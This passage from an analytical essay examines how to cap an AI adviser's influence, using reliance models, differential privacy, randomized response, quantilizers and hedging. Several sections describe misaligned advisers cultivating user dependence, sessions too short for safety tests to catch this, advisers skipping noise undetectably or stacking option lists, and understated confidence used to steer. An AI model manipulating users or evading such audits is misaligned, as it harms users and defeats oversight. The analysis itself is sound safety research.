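In every version, the designer does better if they know something about how the attribute relates to need. Suppose again that 25% of patients need treatment and that the AI system is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, so its advice has no value on average on a straight one-for-one frontier. Now suppose the hospital can choose an attribute that might identify patients who certainly need treatment, but can never pick out a group in which fewer than about 13.4% do. That limit is optimal under Fudenberg and Liang's formula, and the best attribute then isolates about 1,340 of the 10,000 patients.

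With an aligned AI system, all 1,340 patients treated need treatment, and the hospital scores 1,340. At worst, a misaligned system makes the hospital treat 1,340 patients of whom about 180 need it, for a score of about −980. The average is now about 180 instead of zero. The evidence can be decisive for treatment but not against it, which favours the aligned system. A smaller attribute alone would not have raised the average, since it reduces gain and harm equally. The improvement comes from medical knowledge that the hospital had to have already and that the AI system could not falsify.

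All of these results assume a single round of decisions, two possible actions, and a designer who can find an attribute of any size. They also assume that the AI system is either wholly aligned with or wholly opposed to the designer. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, cover partial alignment, such as a financial adviser who charges higher fees than the client would like but invests better than the client could. They prove that being willing to hand over every possible decision requires trust in the adviser's beliefs and nearly perfect agreement in values. Handing over particular kinds of decision can be worthwhile despite considerable disagreement, if the adviser is sufficiently better informed than the client. That supports restricting an adviser by subject, which a uniform cap on influence does not do.

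### Influence that grows with use

A hospital that asks once can fix the AI system's room for manoeuvre in advance. Over many conversations the limit itself may move, and Oberman models how. His starting point is the influence share λ, the fraction of a user's behaviour that follows the advice. Each message changes it:

next λ = (1 − d) · λ + g · (1 − λ).

Here g is how strongly the message builds reliance, d is how fast reliance fades, and 1 − λ is how much further reliance can grow. If g is 0.1 and d is zero, two messages raise λ from 0 to 0.10 and then to 0.19. If d is 0.05 and the adviser keeps sending such messages, λ settles at g/(g + d), or two thirds. Flattering and engaging messages have a high g. Oberman wants a guarantee that holds however good or bad the advice is, so accuracy has no effect on λ, and the model leaves out influence that an adviser earns by being right.

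Oberman measures the user's loss of control by what the user can guarantee, meaning the total payoff that the user can secure whatever the adviser says. Each round pays between 0 and 1, and a payoff one round later counts for γ times as much, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The most that anybody can collect is then 1/(1 − γ). Oberman proves that an influence share of λ reduces the guaranteed total by at most

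λ/(1 − γ)².

In each round, the adviser diverts the user with probability λ. After a diversion, the user can lose at most everything from that round on, which is 1/(1 − γ). Because a diversion can happen in any round, summing the discounted losses over all rounds multiplies this by another 1/(1 − γ).

When γ is 0.9 and λ is 0.05, the bound is 5 out of a possible 10, so a user who follows the adviser one time in twenty might lose half of the possible total. Once λ reaches 1 − γ, the bound is at least as large as the total and is therefore uninformative. For a user who looks far ahead, with γ at 0.99, this happens at an influence share of only 1%.

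Losses can come fairly close to the bound. Oberman describes a world with a good state that gives a reward of 1 each round and a bad state that gives no reward and has no exit. If an adviser with an influence share of 0.05 always steers toward the bad state, the user loses 3.1 out of 10.

The same arithmetic applies to help, which bears on the argument that a tightly capped adviser is useless. In the reverse case, the user starts in the bad state and can leave it only by following the advice, after which the good state lasts forever. The same influence share of 0.05 is then worth 3.1 out of 10 to the user, or 31% of the maximum. One piece of advice in twenty is enough to do a lot of good over time if a single success lasts and the user keeps getting chances. Advice on whether to stop smoking might meet these conditions, but advice on what to order for dinner would not, because a good choice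 tonight does nothing for tomorrow's.

### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

Even an adviser without hostile goals can have a reason to build reliance. Oberman considers one whose only goal is the user's approval in each round. It can give its most helpful answer, or a slightly less useful message that makes the user more dependent. The less useful message gets less approval now, but a user who relies on the adviser second-guesses it less and rates the same answers higher from then on. Building reliance therefore increases the adviser's total approval only if the relationship lasts long enough.

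In his numerical example, λ starts at zero, and a reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1 and raises λ by 0.01. Every later round then adds 0.01 more approval, discounted at γ = 0.95. In a 15-round session, a message in the first round has 14 rounds after it, and their discounted gains total about 0.097. This is slightly less than the 0.1 lost, so the best policy is to answer helpfully throughout. A sixteenth round raises the total gain to about 0.102, which makes building reliance worthwhile.

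Oberman chose the numbers behind the switch at 16 to illustrate the theorem, and nobody has measured them for a real assistant. If each message built reliance twice as fast, the longest session without an incentive to cultivate dependence would be 6 rounds. The more robust finding is that the same adviser, with the same goal, can behave well in short sessions and cultivate dependence in long ones, so a safety test made up of short conversations would miss the problem.

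A check at launch would miss it too. An inspector might confirm that users ignore the adviser on its first day, so that λ is zero. Oberman's formula predicts that, if the relationship then has no time limit, the adviser will build reliance for 64 rounds, until the user follows it about 47% of the time. A rule that no message may change behaviour by more than the current λ does not help, because λ is already the most that any message can change it, and λ rises with the user's reliance.

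### What a cap and a reset leave open

Oberman analyses two safeguards that the conversation cannot loosen. The first is an outside cap that keeps λ below a fixed level. Substituting this cap for λ in the formula above gives a limit on how much of the guarantee the user can lose at any point. It also gives a limit on the total loss from the first day, provided the user otherwise follows their own best plan.

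The cap does not limit how far the adviser can eventually steer the world. In the example with the good and bad states, a user under a 5% cap has a 95% chance of staying in the good state each round. After 50 rounds, the chance of still being there is below 8%, and it keeps falling toward zero. The loss measured from the first day remains at 3.1 out of 10 because discounting gives late losses little weight. But by round 50 the user has very probably lost all the remaining value, and lowering the cap then would not restore it.

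The cap also does not change the adviser's incentive to seek more influence, as long as the adviser can send at least one more reliance-building message without exceeding the cap.

The second safeguard is a reset, which ends the session after a fixed number of rounds and returns λ to its starting level. If sessions are short enough, as with the 15 rounds in the example, the reset removes the reason to build reliance. It doesn't limit the adviser's influence within a session, which can be large if the user already trusts the adviser at the start. In practice, wiping the adviser's memory may do little to change the user's habit of relying on it. Neither safeguard prevents the user's own skills from fading with disuse.

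Oberman concedes that a cap limits helpful influence along with harmful, and that resets give up memory and continuity "that do real good". His measure of lost control doesn't distinguish between a kind adviser and a cruel one. Users lose nothing in practice if an adviser always tells them to carry on as they were, but they can guarantee less as λ grows, because they could not resist if the adviser changed its behaviour. The loss bound therefore measures a user's exposure to harm, which may be very different from the harm they suffer.

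Oberman shows that the bound on lost guarantees still holds for users who reason from the advice to a plan of their own, like the earlier driver who took a third route. A user who can also learn from messages can always disregard them, and so can guarantee at least as much as one who never learns from them. But this holds only for the user's best possible plan. A real driver might infer traffic where there is none and take a much worse road. Because λ counts only obedience, a cap on λ would not account for that influence, however large it became.

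A cap also needs someone outside the relationship to enforce it. Oberman observes that the people who run an institution probably use the same advisers, so a cap may not stay independent of the influence it is supposed to limit.

### A privacy budget on the adviser's signals

*Differentially Private Bayesian Persuasion* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies differential privacy to a sender who wants to influence a decision. It starts from a standard model of persuasion, in which the sender knows some facts and commits in advance to a rule for turning them into signals. The receiver knows the rule, updates their beliefs correctly on seeing the signal, and then does what is best for themselves. The paper adds the condition that the signals must be differentially private with respect to each person in the sender's database.

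In their example, an auctioneer wants to sell an advertiser space that one web user will see. The advertiser gains 1 from buying if that user is a likely customer and loses 1 if not, so it buys when it believes the chance is at least one half. It initially puts the chance at 47.5%. The auctioneer earns 1 from a sale and does not care whether the advertiser profits.

Without a privacy condition, the auctioneer can signal "buy" for every likely customer and for just enough of the others to bring the advertiser's belief down to one half. It then makes a sale 95% of the time. With a privacy budget of ε = 0.1, no signal can raise the belief from 47.5% to one half, so the auctioneer never makes a sale. If it may use the looser version of differential privacy, with ε = 0.095 and an added constant of 0.01, it makes a sale 54.1% of the time.

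The fall from 95% to nothing partly reflects the choice of example. Pan and colleagues set the advertiser's starting belief just too low for a budget of 0.1 to raise it to one half. If the belief started at 48% instead, their formulas would allow a sale about 55% of the time under the same budget. The same small budget can eliminate an adviser's influence or leave much of it intact, depending on how close the user already is to changing their mind.

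The privacy condition protects the person in the database but doesn't benefit the advertiser, whose expected profit is zero in all three versions of the example. When the advertiser buys, it is as likely to lose 1 as to gain 1, and when it doesn't buy, it gets nothing. The condition costs the auctioneer up to its entire income.

Such a condition also differs from an influence budget. When the belief starts at 48%, a permitted signal can take the advertiser from certainly not buying to certainly buying, a change that exceeds any finite influence budget. The condition instead limits the effect of the web user's data, so whether that person is a likely customer can change the probability of a sale by a factor of at most about 1.105.

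Most advisers with an agenda are probably more like the auctioneer than like a misaligned AI system that wants the user to fail. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) examines how much such an adviser can help when its influence is not capped. In the model, the facts are a string of ones and zeros. The user wants to guess each digit correctly, while the AI system wants the user to guess "one" as often as possible. Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the AI system uses the signalling strategy that best serves its own goal, the user does at most 1.5 times as well as by guessing alone. A user who would get six out of ten digits right alone could therefore expect to get at most nine right with advice. When the digits are statistically independent, the advice does not improve the user's expected score, so an adviser can greatly influence the guesses without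 making them more accurate.

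## Can deliberately random advice play the part of noise?

The most direct way to keep an adviser within an influence budget is to make its recommendations partly random. Laplace noise suits a count, because a count that is off by ten is still usable. But most advice is a choice of one option from a list, such as surgery, and numerical noise can't be added to that. Survey researchers were randomising answers of this kind decades before anyone defined differential privacy.

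### A spinner that hides the answer

*Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) proposed a method for asking questions that people tend to evade. Suppose everybody belongs to group A or group B and would rather not reveal which. Each respondent gets a spinner that points to A with probability p and to B otherwise. The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only "yes" or "no" to whether it points to their own group. The interviewer doesn't know where the spinner pointed, so no single answer settles which group the respondent belongs to.

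The interviewer can still estimate the size of each group. If p is 0.75 and a share π of the population belongs to group A, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.75π + 0.25(1 − π). If 40% of respondents say "yes", solving for π gives 30%. The randomness makes this estimate less precise, so the survey needs more respondents. For an evenly divided population and p = 0.75, Warner calculates that about 400 respondents with spinners give the same precision as 100 truthful answers to a direct question. The number needed rises steeply as p approaches one half, where the answers contain no information. At p = 0.525, Warner's formula gives about 40,000.

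When p is 0.75, a member of group A is three times as likely to say "yes" as a member of group B, which corresponds to a privacy budget of ln 3, or about 1.1. When p is 0.525, the budget is 0.1. *Nonparametric extensions of randomized response for private confidence sets* (2022) describes a version with a biased coin, in which the respondent tells the truth after heads and says "yes" or "no" at random after tails. For a budget of 0.1, the coin must come up heads about 5% of the time, so the respondent answers at random about 95% of the time. A survey can make up for this with more respondents, but a user with one decision to make gets only one such answer.

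### Randomising a recommendation

To apply randomized response to advice, suppose there are k options and the adviser's draft names the one it considers best. An outside mechanism sends that option to the user with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

and each of the other options with probability 1/(e^ε + k − 1). Every option is then e^ε times as likely to reach the user when the draft names it as when the draft names something else, which is the most that the budget allows. The table gives the chance that the user receives the adviser's first choice.

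| Influence budget ε | 2 options | 10 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind draw) | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 69% | 17% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 60% |

No other mechanism can do better if each option is equally likely to be the adviser's first choice. Suppose an option reaches the user with probability r when the draft names it. Under the budget, the same option must reach the user with probability at least r/e^ε when the draft names something else. For any one draft, the probabilities of all k options therefore add up to at least r + (k − 1)r/e^ε. This sum cannot exceed 1, so r is at most the figure in the formula. If r differs between options, averaging over the drafts gives the same limit. For surveys with two answers, *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response* (2016) derives the most accurate schemes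 under both the strict and the looser definition of differential privacy. *A Simple Algorithm for Estimating Distribution Parameters from $n$-Dimensional Randomized Binary Responses* (2018) cites a proof that Warner's scheme is optimal for a single yes-or-no question, however one measures the loss.

The more options an adviser chooses from, the larger the budget it needs to be equally reliable. For 95% reliability, the budget must be about 2.9 with two options, 5.1 with ten and 7.5 with a hundred. A budget that makes an adviser fairly dependable on whether to have an operation would leave it nearly useless for picking one investment fund out of a hundred.

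Reliability in this sense may overstate the loss, because the second-best fund is often almost as good as the best. But when randomized response doesn't pass on the adviser's first choice, it is as likely to pick the worst option as the second best.

### Weighting the options by score

A mechanism that considers how good each option is can avoid some of this loss. McSherry and Talwar's 2007 paper *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* presents one for problems such as auctions, where a slight change in the price can take the seller's revenue from the maximum to zero. Adding noise to the best price could wipe out that revenue, just as adding a few minutes to a recommended train time could send a traveller to an empty platform. Their exponential mechanism instead chooses randomly among the available options, favouring those with higher scores. Ted's blog post *Choosing things privately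 with the exponential mechanism* introduces the method with a poll to find the best science-fiction books of 2020.

Let u(a) be the score of option a, and let Δ be the sensitivity, which here is the most that one source of advice can change any option's score. The mechanism chooses option a with probability proportional to

exp(ε · u(a) / 2Δ).

If one source changes its scores, each of these weights changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and so does their total. The mechanism divides each weight by the total to get a probability, so the probability of any option changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

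The same weights show how far the choice is likely to fall short. An option that scores t below the best has exp(−εt/2Δ) times the best option's weight. With k options, the chance of choosing any that fall short by t or more is at most k · exp(−εt/2Δ). Setting this chance to 5% shows that, with 95% probability, the chosen option's score is within

(2Δ/ε) · ln(k/0.05)

of the best.

Suppose there are ten options with scores from 0 to 1, and ε is 1. If one adviser supplies the scores, it can move any of them across the whole range, so Δ is 1. The formula then guarantees a choice within 10.6 of the best, but every option meets that guarantee because the scores differ by at most 1. If the best option scores 1 and the others score 0, the mechanism picks the best only 15% of the time, while randomized response picks it 23% of the time with the same budget.

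Now suppose the score is the average of ratings from 100 sources. Each source can change the average by at most 0.01, and the guaranteed limit on the shortfall drops to about 0.11 of the payoff range. If the best option leads nine tied rivals by 0.1, the mechanism picks it 94% of the time. Averaging helps because the score hardly depends on any one source, just as the hospital's count hardly depended on any one patient.

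This works only if the sources are separate. If five of the 100 are versions of the same model with the same agenda, the mechanism has to treat them as one source with a sensitivity of 0.05, and the guaranteed limit on the shortfall rises to 0.53. With a bloc of 20, the limit is 2.1, which again guarantees nothing. McSherry and Talwar describe differentially private mechanisms as resilient to coalitions, but if the whole coalition shares a fixed budget, accuracy falls as the coalition grows.

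McSherry and Talwar also point out that participants with little effect on the outcome have little incentive to lie. If a source earns a $1,000 commission whenever one option wins, a budget of 0.1 limits its expected gain from lying to about $50. But telling the truth affects the outcome just as little, so the cap alone doesn't make honesty more profitable than lying. Adding a modest penalty for lying would help, since a fine too small to outweigh $1,000 might outweigh $50.

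### Drawing from ordinary advice

Choosing at random from a list can itself be dangerous. If one of ten options is to put one's savings into a fraudulent scheme, randomized response with a budget of 0.1 recommends the fraud at least 9.9% of the time, even with a perfect adviser, which is more often than most human advisers would recommend it.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a safer kind of random choice, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as what people usually do in the same situation, ranks them by expected payoff, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. For advice, the starting distribution could be the recommendations that competent human advisers would give. A 0.1-quantilizer would then pick at random from the tenth of those recommendations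 that the AI system ranks highest.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) formally defines quantilizers and proves that they make no action more than 1/q times as likely as in the starting distribution. If one human adviser in 1,000 would tell a client to empty a pension fund, a 0.1-quantilizer based on human advice gives that advice at most one time in 100, however it ranks the options. The expected harm from its advice is likewise at most ten times that from the human advice. On the logarithmic scale of an influence budget, this limit is ln(1/q), or about 2.3 for q = 0.1.

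The quantilizer limits how much more likely an action can become, but not how much less likely. Actions below the cut have zero probability, however common they were before, so the quantilizer doesn't satisfy any finite two-sided influence budget. The difference matters most when there are few options. Suppose human advisers are evenly divided between the shopkeeper's two leases and q is 0.5. Whoever controls the ranking can then make the quantilizer recommend either lease every time, although ln(1/q) is only 0.69. A two-sided budget of 0.69 would limit the adviser's first choice to a probability of two thirds. A quantilizer protects against bizarre advice but hardly restrains an adviser that steers users between ordinary options. Reducing ln(1/q) to 0.1 would mean discarding only the worst-ranked 9.5% of ordinary advice.

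Carey examines when quantilization protects against mistakes in the ranking. He divides an action's result into a part that the score measures and a hidden part that it doesn't. If the average hidden loss in the starting distribution is at most c, and no action has hidden benefits, a quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most c/q. Suppose ordinary financial advice has an average hidden loss of up to $20 per client. A 0.1-quantilizer's average hidden loss could then be as high as $200 per client, so it has a better guarantee than ordinary advice only if the ranking raises the measured result by more than $180. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post on the same theory, adds that moving away from imitation makes sense only if some fairly common actions score much better than average.

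The guarantee fails if hidden benefits have no upper limit. Ordinary advice might then have low hidden harm on average only because a few very beneficial recommendations offset very harmful ones, and the quantilizer might discard the beneficial ones. Carey proves that in this case only imitating the starting distribution has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored on leaning forward, and a program that maximised the score learned to fall over. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better by the designer's true standard than programs that maximised the measured score. But only a 0.01-quantilizer on the hopping task did substantially better than imitating human players, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. These were small tests in simple simulations,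 and the quantilizers chose actions instead of giving advice, so the results are weak evidence about how well the method would work with a present-day AI adviser.

MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Repeated advice has the same problem because if each of three recommendations can become ten times as likely as usual, a particular sequence of all three can become 1,000 times as likely. Quantilizers also depend on the starting distribution, so an adviser that could choose that distribution could evade the limit.

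### Asking again

Users who know that an answer is partly random can ask the same question again. Wang (2026), in *Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation*, analyses this with a program that queries an AI system whose answers vary at random. Wang distinguishes fresh answers, where every request gets a new random draw, from cached answers, where the system stores its first answer and repeats it.

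If the adviser randomizes its answer afresh each time, a user can ask a two-option question repeatedly and follow the majority. When each answer is right 52.5% of the time, the majority needs about 1,080 answers to be right 95% of the time, by a normal approximation. (Wang's formula gives about 2,390, but it is meant for targets very close to certainty and overestimates the number needed at 95%.) Few people would ask 1,080 times, but a short computer program could. At ε = 1, where each answer is right 73% of the time, eleven answers are enough.

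This uses an influence budget very inefficiently. The 1,080 answers use 108 in total, while a single answer that is right 95% of the time uses about 2.9. The total is so high because the guarantee has to cover everything a user might do with the answers. A user who follows the majority is 19 times as likely to take lease A when the draft recommends it as when the draft recommends lease B, and a budget of about 2.9 is enough to allow that ratio. But another user might act only if all 1,080 answers agreed, and a unanimous run for lease A is e^108 times as likely when the draft recommends lease A as when it recommends lease B.

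A limit on the total budget would stop the user long before repeated answers averaged out the noise. With a total budget of ε = 1, the user could get ten answers at ε = 0.1 each, and the majority would be right 56% of the time if a coin flip settled ties. A single answer that used the whole budget would be right 73% of the time.

Averaging removes only the noise that the mechanism added, so the user recovers the adviser's draft and loses the protection against it. If the adviser secretly wants the shopkeeper to take the bad lease, each answer is right 47.5% of the time, and after 1,080 answers the majority is wrong 95% of the time. Wang notes that, in general, a majority amplifies whichever answer is more likely, so it helps only if that answer is right.

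Caching prevents this kind of averaging. In Wang's model, if two equally likely states of the world produce answer distributions with total variation distance d, a single cached answer lets the user identify the true state with probability at most (1 + d)/2. In the lease example, d is 0.05, so the limit is 52.5%, however often the shopkeeper repeats the question.

But Wang also shows that different questions can add evidence even if the system caches every answer. The shopkeeper could ask which lease to take, then which to avoid, and then which building has the sounder roof. If each question gets its own random draw, the answers together reveal more than any one of them. A useful cache would have to link all three questions to the same decision. It would also have to cover two business partners who asked separately and compared their answers. Counting every message against one total budget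 would avoid having to match questions, provided the partners shared an account.

Users who can check an answer before acting on it don't need a majority. Suppose a boiler has one of ten possible faults and a mechanic can test for each. Testing in random order takes 5.5 tests on average. Now suppose the mechanic keeps asking an adviser that is perfect apart from the deliberate randomness, and skips any fault already ruled out. If each answer is randomized afresh, the average falls to 5.3 tests at ε = 0.1 and 3.4 at ε = 1. By Wang's formula, the mechanic has to ask 9.1 times on average at ε = 0.1 and 4.3 times at ε = 1.

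### Who adds the noise

In Warner's survey, respondents operate the spinner themselves. *Locally Differentially-Private Randomized Response for Discrete Distribution Learning* (2018) places this method under local privacy, which randomizes each piece of data separately instead of having a central database add noise to its answers. Warner assumes respondents truthfully report what the spinner shows. This is plausible because the randomness protects them, giving them less reason to lie.

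An adviser has the opposite incentive, because the noise protects the user from the adviser. An adviser with a harmful agenda would gain by leaving the noise out. It could also blame bad advice on randomness, since even an honest mechanism often sends the worse option. It could follow the rules almost all the time and skip the noise only when a decision mattered to its agenda.

Auditors would struggle to notice if an adviser skipped the randomization in a few cases. Suppose an adviser should send its first choice 52.5% of the time, but in one case out of 100 it sends that choice with certainty. Its overall rate rises to just under 53%. An inspector who compared every draft with the message sent would need about 120,000 messages to have a 95% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. An inspector who could see only the messages might never detect it.

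The noise therefore has to come from a separate program that the adviser does not control. The adviser submits its draft, and the program makes a random draw and sends the user the result. The adviser must not be able to predict the draw, because if it knew the program was about to swap lease A for lease B, it could submit A to get B. The program also has to send a standard description of the chosen option in place of the adviser's explanation.

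Somebody other than the adviser also has to write the list of options. Otherwise the adviser could fill it with ten investments that all serve its agenda, and the program would pick one of them at random. People often want an adviser to suggest an option they hadn't thought of, and this requirement rules that out.

### Whether it is honest

With two options and a budget of 0.1, the mechanism sends the user the option the adviser considers worse 47.5% of the time. If the user believes that every message is the adviser's best judgement, this is deceptive, and the cap on influence doesn't excuse it. A doctor who secretly tossed a coin before recommending an operation would be in serious trouble, even if the coin had protected some patients from the doctor's bad judgement.

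In Warner's method, the interviewer knows the odds on the spinner and interprets the answers accordingly, so the method doesn't deceive them. An adviser's operator could likewise tell the user that the recommendation comes from a random draw and matches the adviser's first choice 52.5% of the time. The cap would still hold, because it applies to any user, including one who knows exactly how the mechanism works.

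Disclosure does make the advice less useful to anyone who already has an opinion. Suppose the shopkeeper is 60% sure that lease A is better, and a mechanism that is right 52.5% of the time recommends lease B. He should then be 57.6% sure of lease A and still choose it. A shopkeeper who reasons correctly will switch to the recommended lease only if he was less than 52.5% sure of his own choice. Without disclosure, he might change his mind more often, but only because he overestimated how reliable the advice was.

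Alternatively, the mechanism could avoid false recommendations by passing on the adviser's true first choice 5% of the time, at random, and otherwise giving no recommendation. A shopkeeper with no opinion would follow an accurate recommendation when he got one and toss a coin when he didn't, so he would pick the right lease 52.5% of the time. Randomized response at ε = 0.1 gives the same result, with the same total variation distance of 0.05 between the messages for the two drafts.

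However, this scheme doesn't satisfy any finite influence budget, because the user never receives a recommendation for lease A unless the adviser chose it. One time in twenty, the adviser has its full influence over the user, much as the misaligned AI system did when the hospital gave it full access by lottery. The scheme is also much easier to defeat. If every request gets a new draw, the shopkeeper can keep asking until the adviser makes a recommendation, which takes 20 requests on average.

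## Can hedged advice play the part of noise?

Human advisers often hedge but rarely randomise their advice. Hedging seems a more natural way to soften an adviser's influence, and it doesn't require anyone to recommend the worse option. An adviser can hedge in three different ways. It can state its honest probability, as a doctor does when she says that an operation will probably help. It can claim less confidence than it has. Or it can offer several options instead of one, as a doctor does when she describes three treatments and leaves the choice to the patient.

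None of these is noise in the sense that differential privacy requires. Noise protects a patient's record by making every output almost equally likely whatever the record contains. An adviser usually hedges its draft by a fixed rule. If it says "probably lease A" whenever it favours lease A and "probably lease B" whenever it favours lease B, the word "probably" doesn't hide which lease it favours, and a user who follows the advice will still take that lease.

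### Honest probabilities give advice more influence

Suppose the shopkeeper who must choose between two leases can pay a surveyor $1,500 to find out for certain which one has the $10,000 repair bill. An adviser has also looked at the leases. The adviser's recommendation is right 90% of the time when the evidence is strong and 60% of the time when it is weak, and half of such cases are of each kind.

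If the adviser only names a lease, it is right 75% of the time overall. Following it would cost the shopkeeper $2,500 on average, so he does better to pay the surveyor $1,500, and the advice is worth nothing to him. If the adviser also states its honest probability, he can follow the 90% recommendations, at an average cost of $1,000, and call the surveyor after the 60% ones. This lowers his average cost from $1,500 to $1,250. The probability makes the advice worth $250 by giving the adviser influence, since it now settles half the cases instead of leaving them all to the surveyor.

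A dishonest adviser can use the same number. If it says "90%" about the bad lease, the shopkeeper skips the survey that would have saved him. He also can't tell from one conversation whether an adviser's probabilities are honest, and language models have a poor record of stating their confidence accurately. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding by Harsha and colleagues (2023) that models reported near-maximum confidence, 94% on average, however good their explanations were. It also cites Ulmer and colleagues (2025), who found that models hedge little because they tend to prioritize decisiveness. Both findings concern older models, and Eikema and colleagues (2025) improved the calibration of hedges with further training.

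### Understated confidence and a 60% threshold

An adviser could instead reduce its influence by claiming less confidence than it has. If a user acts only when the adviser's stated confidence is above some threshold, this either leaves the user's decision unchanged or stops them from acting.

Suppose a patient gains 2 points if an operation works, loses 3 if it fails, and scores zero by waiting. If p is the chance that the operation works, surgery is worthwhile when 2p is at least 3(1 − p), which means p must be at least 60%. Without advice, the patient puts the chance at 50% and waits. The adviser believes the chance is 90%, and the patient believes whatever figure the adviser states.

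| Stated confidence | Patient's decision | Expected gain if the true chance is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Surgery | 1.5 |
| 65% | Surgery | 1.5 |
| 55% | Wait | 0 |

Understating the chance by 25 points doesn't change the patient's decision, but understating it by 35 removes the adviser's influence and all the benefit of the advice. A small influence budget would allow the adviser to make the patient slightly more likely to have surgery, but no stated figure has that effect.

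Each patient still makes an all-or-nothing choice, but across a large group the effect of understatement can look gradual. If patients' thresholds are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, then 80% of them have surgery when told 90%, 30% when told 65%, and 10% when told 55%.

Understatement is also a convenient way to steer people. If surgery has a 65% chance of success, an adviser could deliberately steer a patient away from it by saying 55%, and few people would call a ten-point difference a lie. An honest adviser that subtracted ten points from every estimate out of caution would have the same effect on this patient unintentionally.

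A patient who learned that the adviser always subtracts 25 points could read "65%" as 90% and get the same information an honest figure would have given. Understatement therefore limits the adviser's influence only on users who don't know about it, whereas Warner's spinner protects respondents even when the interviewer knows the odds.

### What garbling can do for a careful user

To garble a message is to produce a second message from it, using only the first message and perhaps a random draw. A result that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s implies that the garbled message is never worth more than the original to a user who knows how each message relates to the facts and makes the best use of it.

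To prove this, suppose a user has a plan for acting on the garbled message. If they received the original message instead, they could garble it themselves by the same rule and follow the same plan, with the same expected payoff. The original message therefore allows at least that payoff, and may allow a better one. Blackwell also proved the converse. If one source of messages is worth at least as much as another in every possible decision, whatever the payoffs, then the second is equivalent to a garbling of the first.

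For example, suppose the adviser is right about the leases 90% of the time, and a program reverses one recommendation in five at random. The garbled recommendation is right 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Without a surveyor, the shopkeeper's expected loss rises from $1,000 to $2,600. With the original recommendations, he could have reversed one in five himself, but he would have had no reason to. Randomized response is a garbling of this kind. Leaving out the probability in the surveyor example is another, because it merges the 90% and 60% messages into one. That costs the shopkeeper $250.

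The result assumes a user who interprets messages correctly, and many people don't. Suppose a second patient, with the same 60% threshold, adds 15 points to every figure he hears. When the true chance is 50%, an honest adviser tells him so, but he believes it is 65% and has an operation that loses half a point on average. An adviser that subtracted 15 points first would correct his mistake. But with the same correction, the patient who takes figures at face value would hear 50% when the true chance is 65%, and would turn down an operation worth a quarter of a point. Hedging can therefore improve decisions if the adviser knows how a particular user misreads it, but the adviser would then also know how to mislead that user.

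### Offering a list

When an adviser offers several options, how much of the decision is left to the user depends on which options the adviser leaves out. If an adviser cuts ten investment funds to three and the client picks one of the three at random, each listed fund's chance of being picked rises from 10% to 33%. The chance for each of the other seven falls to zero, which breaks any finite influence budget, as Taylor's quantilizer did. If two of the three listed funds charge absurd fees, any sensible client will take the third, so the list is effectively a single recommendation, even though it looks like a free choice.

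A well-made list can still help a great deal. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire. The forest was a grid of 100 tiles, and at each step the player chose one burning tile to put out. An AI agent scored every burning tile from 0 to 1, and the player could choose only among tiles that scored within a set margin of the best. With a margin of 0, the player had essentially one choice, and with a margin of 1, they could choose any burning tile.

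With the best margin, around 0.1, players scored 29.65% better than players without help and 2.31% better than the AI agent alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from the agent, and the players' own judgement added a little. People did best when the system left them little choice, which is consistent with the argument that useful advice needs a lot of influence. But the evidence comes from a single toy game, and Straitouri and colleagues question how far it generalises.

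Their system does contain random noise, but the noise offers no protection. They add a small random amount to the score of every tile except the best, so that average results change smoothly as the designer adjusts the margin. The agent's favourite tile is always on the list, so a list with only one tile reveals the favourite. That list could not have appeared if the agent had ranked another tile first.

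The list in this game is also binding, because the player cannot choose a tile that the system has excluded. An agent that wanted the forest to burn could exclude the tiles that mattered. Strictly, such a system is more than an adviser, because it can block actions as well as give advice. Users could avoid this danger if they could ignore the list, but Straitouri and colleagues did not test that version.

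### How people respond to hedges

Psychologists have tested whether hedging weakens advice, and some kinds of hedging increase its influence. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, ran 12 experiments with 17,615 people, mostly about sports results. In a typical experiment, participants predicted the total points in each of a series of American football games and then saw a statistical model's predictions. Some saw only the model's best guess, such as 45 points. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. Participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's, and earned money if the one they submitted was accurate.

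Adding the range made people about 3 percentage points more likely to submit the model's prediction. The effect was positive in 11 of the 12 experiments, though often too small to be statistically significant within a single experiment. It didn't depend on the width of the range or on whether participants had seen the model's past results. It also didn't differ when Gaertig and Simmons deliberately gave some participants poor predictions, so the range could make bad advice more credible too.

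*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 experiments with 4,806 participants. People thought less of advisers who expressed doubt about themselves by saying they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave ranges or numerical probabilities, or who called one outcome "more likely" than another. When they had to choose, they were more likely to pick an adviser who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice. The business school Chicago Booth's summary of the experiments, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, reports one exception, which is that people disliked it when advisers who otherwise seemed confident added "probably". The experiments measured opinions of advisers and their advice, which may differ from what people go on to do.

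With language models, the exact words matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people were willing to rely on an AI system's answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | People willing to rely on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
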